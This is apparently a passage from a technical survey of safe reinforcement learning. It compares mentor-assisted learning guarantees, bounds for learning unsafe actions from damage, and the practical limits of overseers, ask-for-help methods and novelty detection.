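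| Kosoy | Never enters a trap; sometimes acts optimally | Optimal policy, from the start | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows a policy in the agent's set of mentor models | Mentor, from the agent's current history | Probability of asking goes to zero, at no stated rate |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Has a learnable policy that generalises locally | Mentor's chance of survival, in the same situations | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
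| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Has a learnable policy that generalises locally | Mentor's reward, from the same starting state | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

### Learning from damage

Without an overseer, a learner can still identify unsafe actions if it can survive some damage. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a signal reports damage whenever it occurs. It begins with a set of machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The learner tries machines at random and discards each one the first time it causes damage.

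The expected number of times the learner uses unsafe machines is at most the sum of 1/μ over those machines, where μ is the machine's probability of causing damage on each use. For five machines that each cause damage once in 1,000 uses on average, the bound is 5,000 uses. The learner causes damage at most five times, because it never reuses a machine that has caused damage.

If the designer tolerates a small rate of damage, one failure no longer proves a machine unsafe. Castellano and colleagues then use a sequential test that adds up the evidence after each use. Suppose a machine is unsafe if it fails more than 10% of the time, and the test may wrongly discard at most 5% of the machines that fail no more than 5% of the time. The test then discards an unsafe machine after at most 146 uses on average. If the same limit on wrongful discards must also hold for machines that fail up to 9% of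 the time, that bound rises to about 5,070 uses.

In a Markov decision process, damage may come several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. The learner therefore marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. If the learner can sample any pair at will, the expected number of samples until it has marked every unsafe pair is at most

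(L + 1) × (SA/ρ) × ln(SA + 1),

where L is now the longest delay before damage can appear, and ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. For the 25-square grid with L = 5 and ρ = 0.05, this is about 55,000. Each pair can cause damage at most once before the learner stops sampling it, so there are at most 100 damaging events.

Castellano and colleagues argue that finding safe actions is fundamentally easier than finding the best ones, because their bound does not contain ε or γ. That holds on this grid, where the best rate for near-optimal behaviour is 10⁷. But with a brake that slips once in a million tries, ρ is 0.000001 and the bound rises to about 2.8 billion. The learner also has to know ρ and L, or limits on them, to work out when it has probably finished.

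The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to drive around an obstacle. A learner that already knew the unsafe pairs reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training, while an ordinary learner reached it in 49 after 20,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes spent finding the unsafe pairs, and any of those episodes could have ended in a collision.

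### Competence, timing and recognising what is new

An overseer that is almost always right may not be enough to keep the learner safe. Suppose the advisor in Kosoy's two-state example takes the wrong action once in 1,000 times, and both hypotheses correctly include these mistakes. The advisor might then take either action under either hypothesis, so both actions pass the safety check. The learner never delegates, picks a hypothesis at random and enters the trap half the time. If it had delegated its first action, the risk would have been 0.1%.

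Plaut and colleagues do not require a perfect mentor, but their guarantee is only as strong as the mentor's performance over the whole run. If the mentor is likely to cause a disaster at some point, a learner that is just as likely to cause one has no regret. They suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

The overseer must also know what to do in states it would never have entered on its own. Kosoy's conditions apply in every state, including those reached only through the learner's choices. A pilot who never flies into storms, for example, may not know how to get out of one. Cohen and Hutter raise a related concern about overseers who monitor a learner and intervene when they see danger. They warn that such an overseer may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the overseer would never have followed it.

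In all these models, the overseer responds within the same step, and asking carries no penalty. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres if a driver takes two seconds to respond, and the theorems do not address what the car should do in the meantime. The workload may also be a problem. At one step per second, 32,000 questions in a million steps means about one every 32 seconds for nearly 12 days.

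An agent can also ask for help after it gets into trouble, rather than before. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to detect and avoid states they cannot leave unaided, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If an agent enters such a state, it asks for help. This method needed fewer interventions than earlier methods, and a person does not have to watch all of the training. But it only works if someone can reverse the mistake, for instance by putting the object back.

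The learner must also recognise when a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does not need to know L or how to describe situations numerically, but it needs exact distances to its earlier examples. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. A poor measure of distance can be dangerous. If the robot measures only the height of a ledge, it will treat a 30 cm drop onto thin ice as familiar after seeing a 30 cm drop onto rock.

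*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports a failure of this sort in a game where an agent has to reach a coin. As a benchmark, the researchers used the test levels to train several rules for when to ask for help, which would not be possible in practice. With a rule based on the game's raw observations, the agent asked consistently when the coin was in the middle of the level. With a rule based on the trained agent's internal features, it mostly asked near ledges, regardless of the coin's position. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The paper concludes that if an agent's internal features leave out what has changed, any rule for asking that relies on them without further supervision will be fundamentally limited. Among the rules that did not use the test levels, asking at random performed well.
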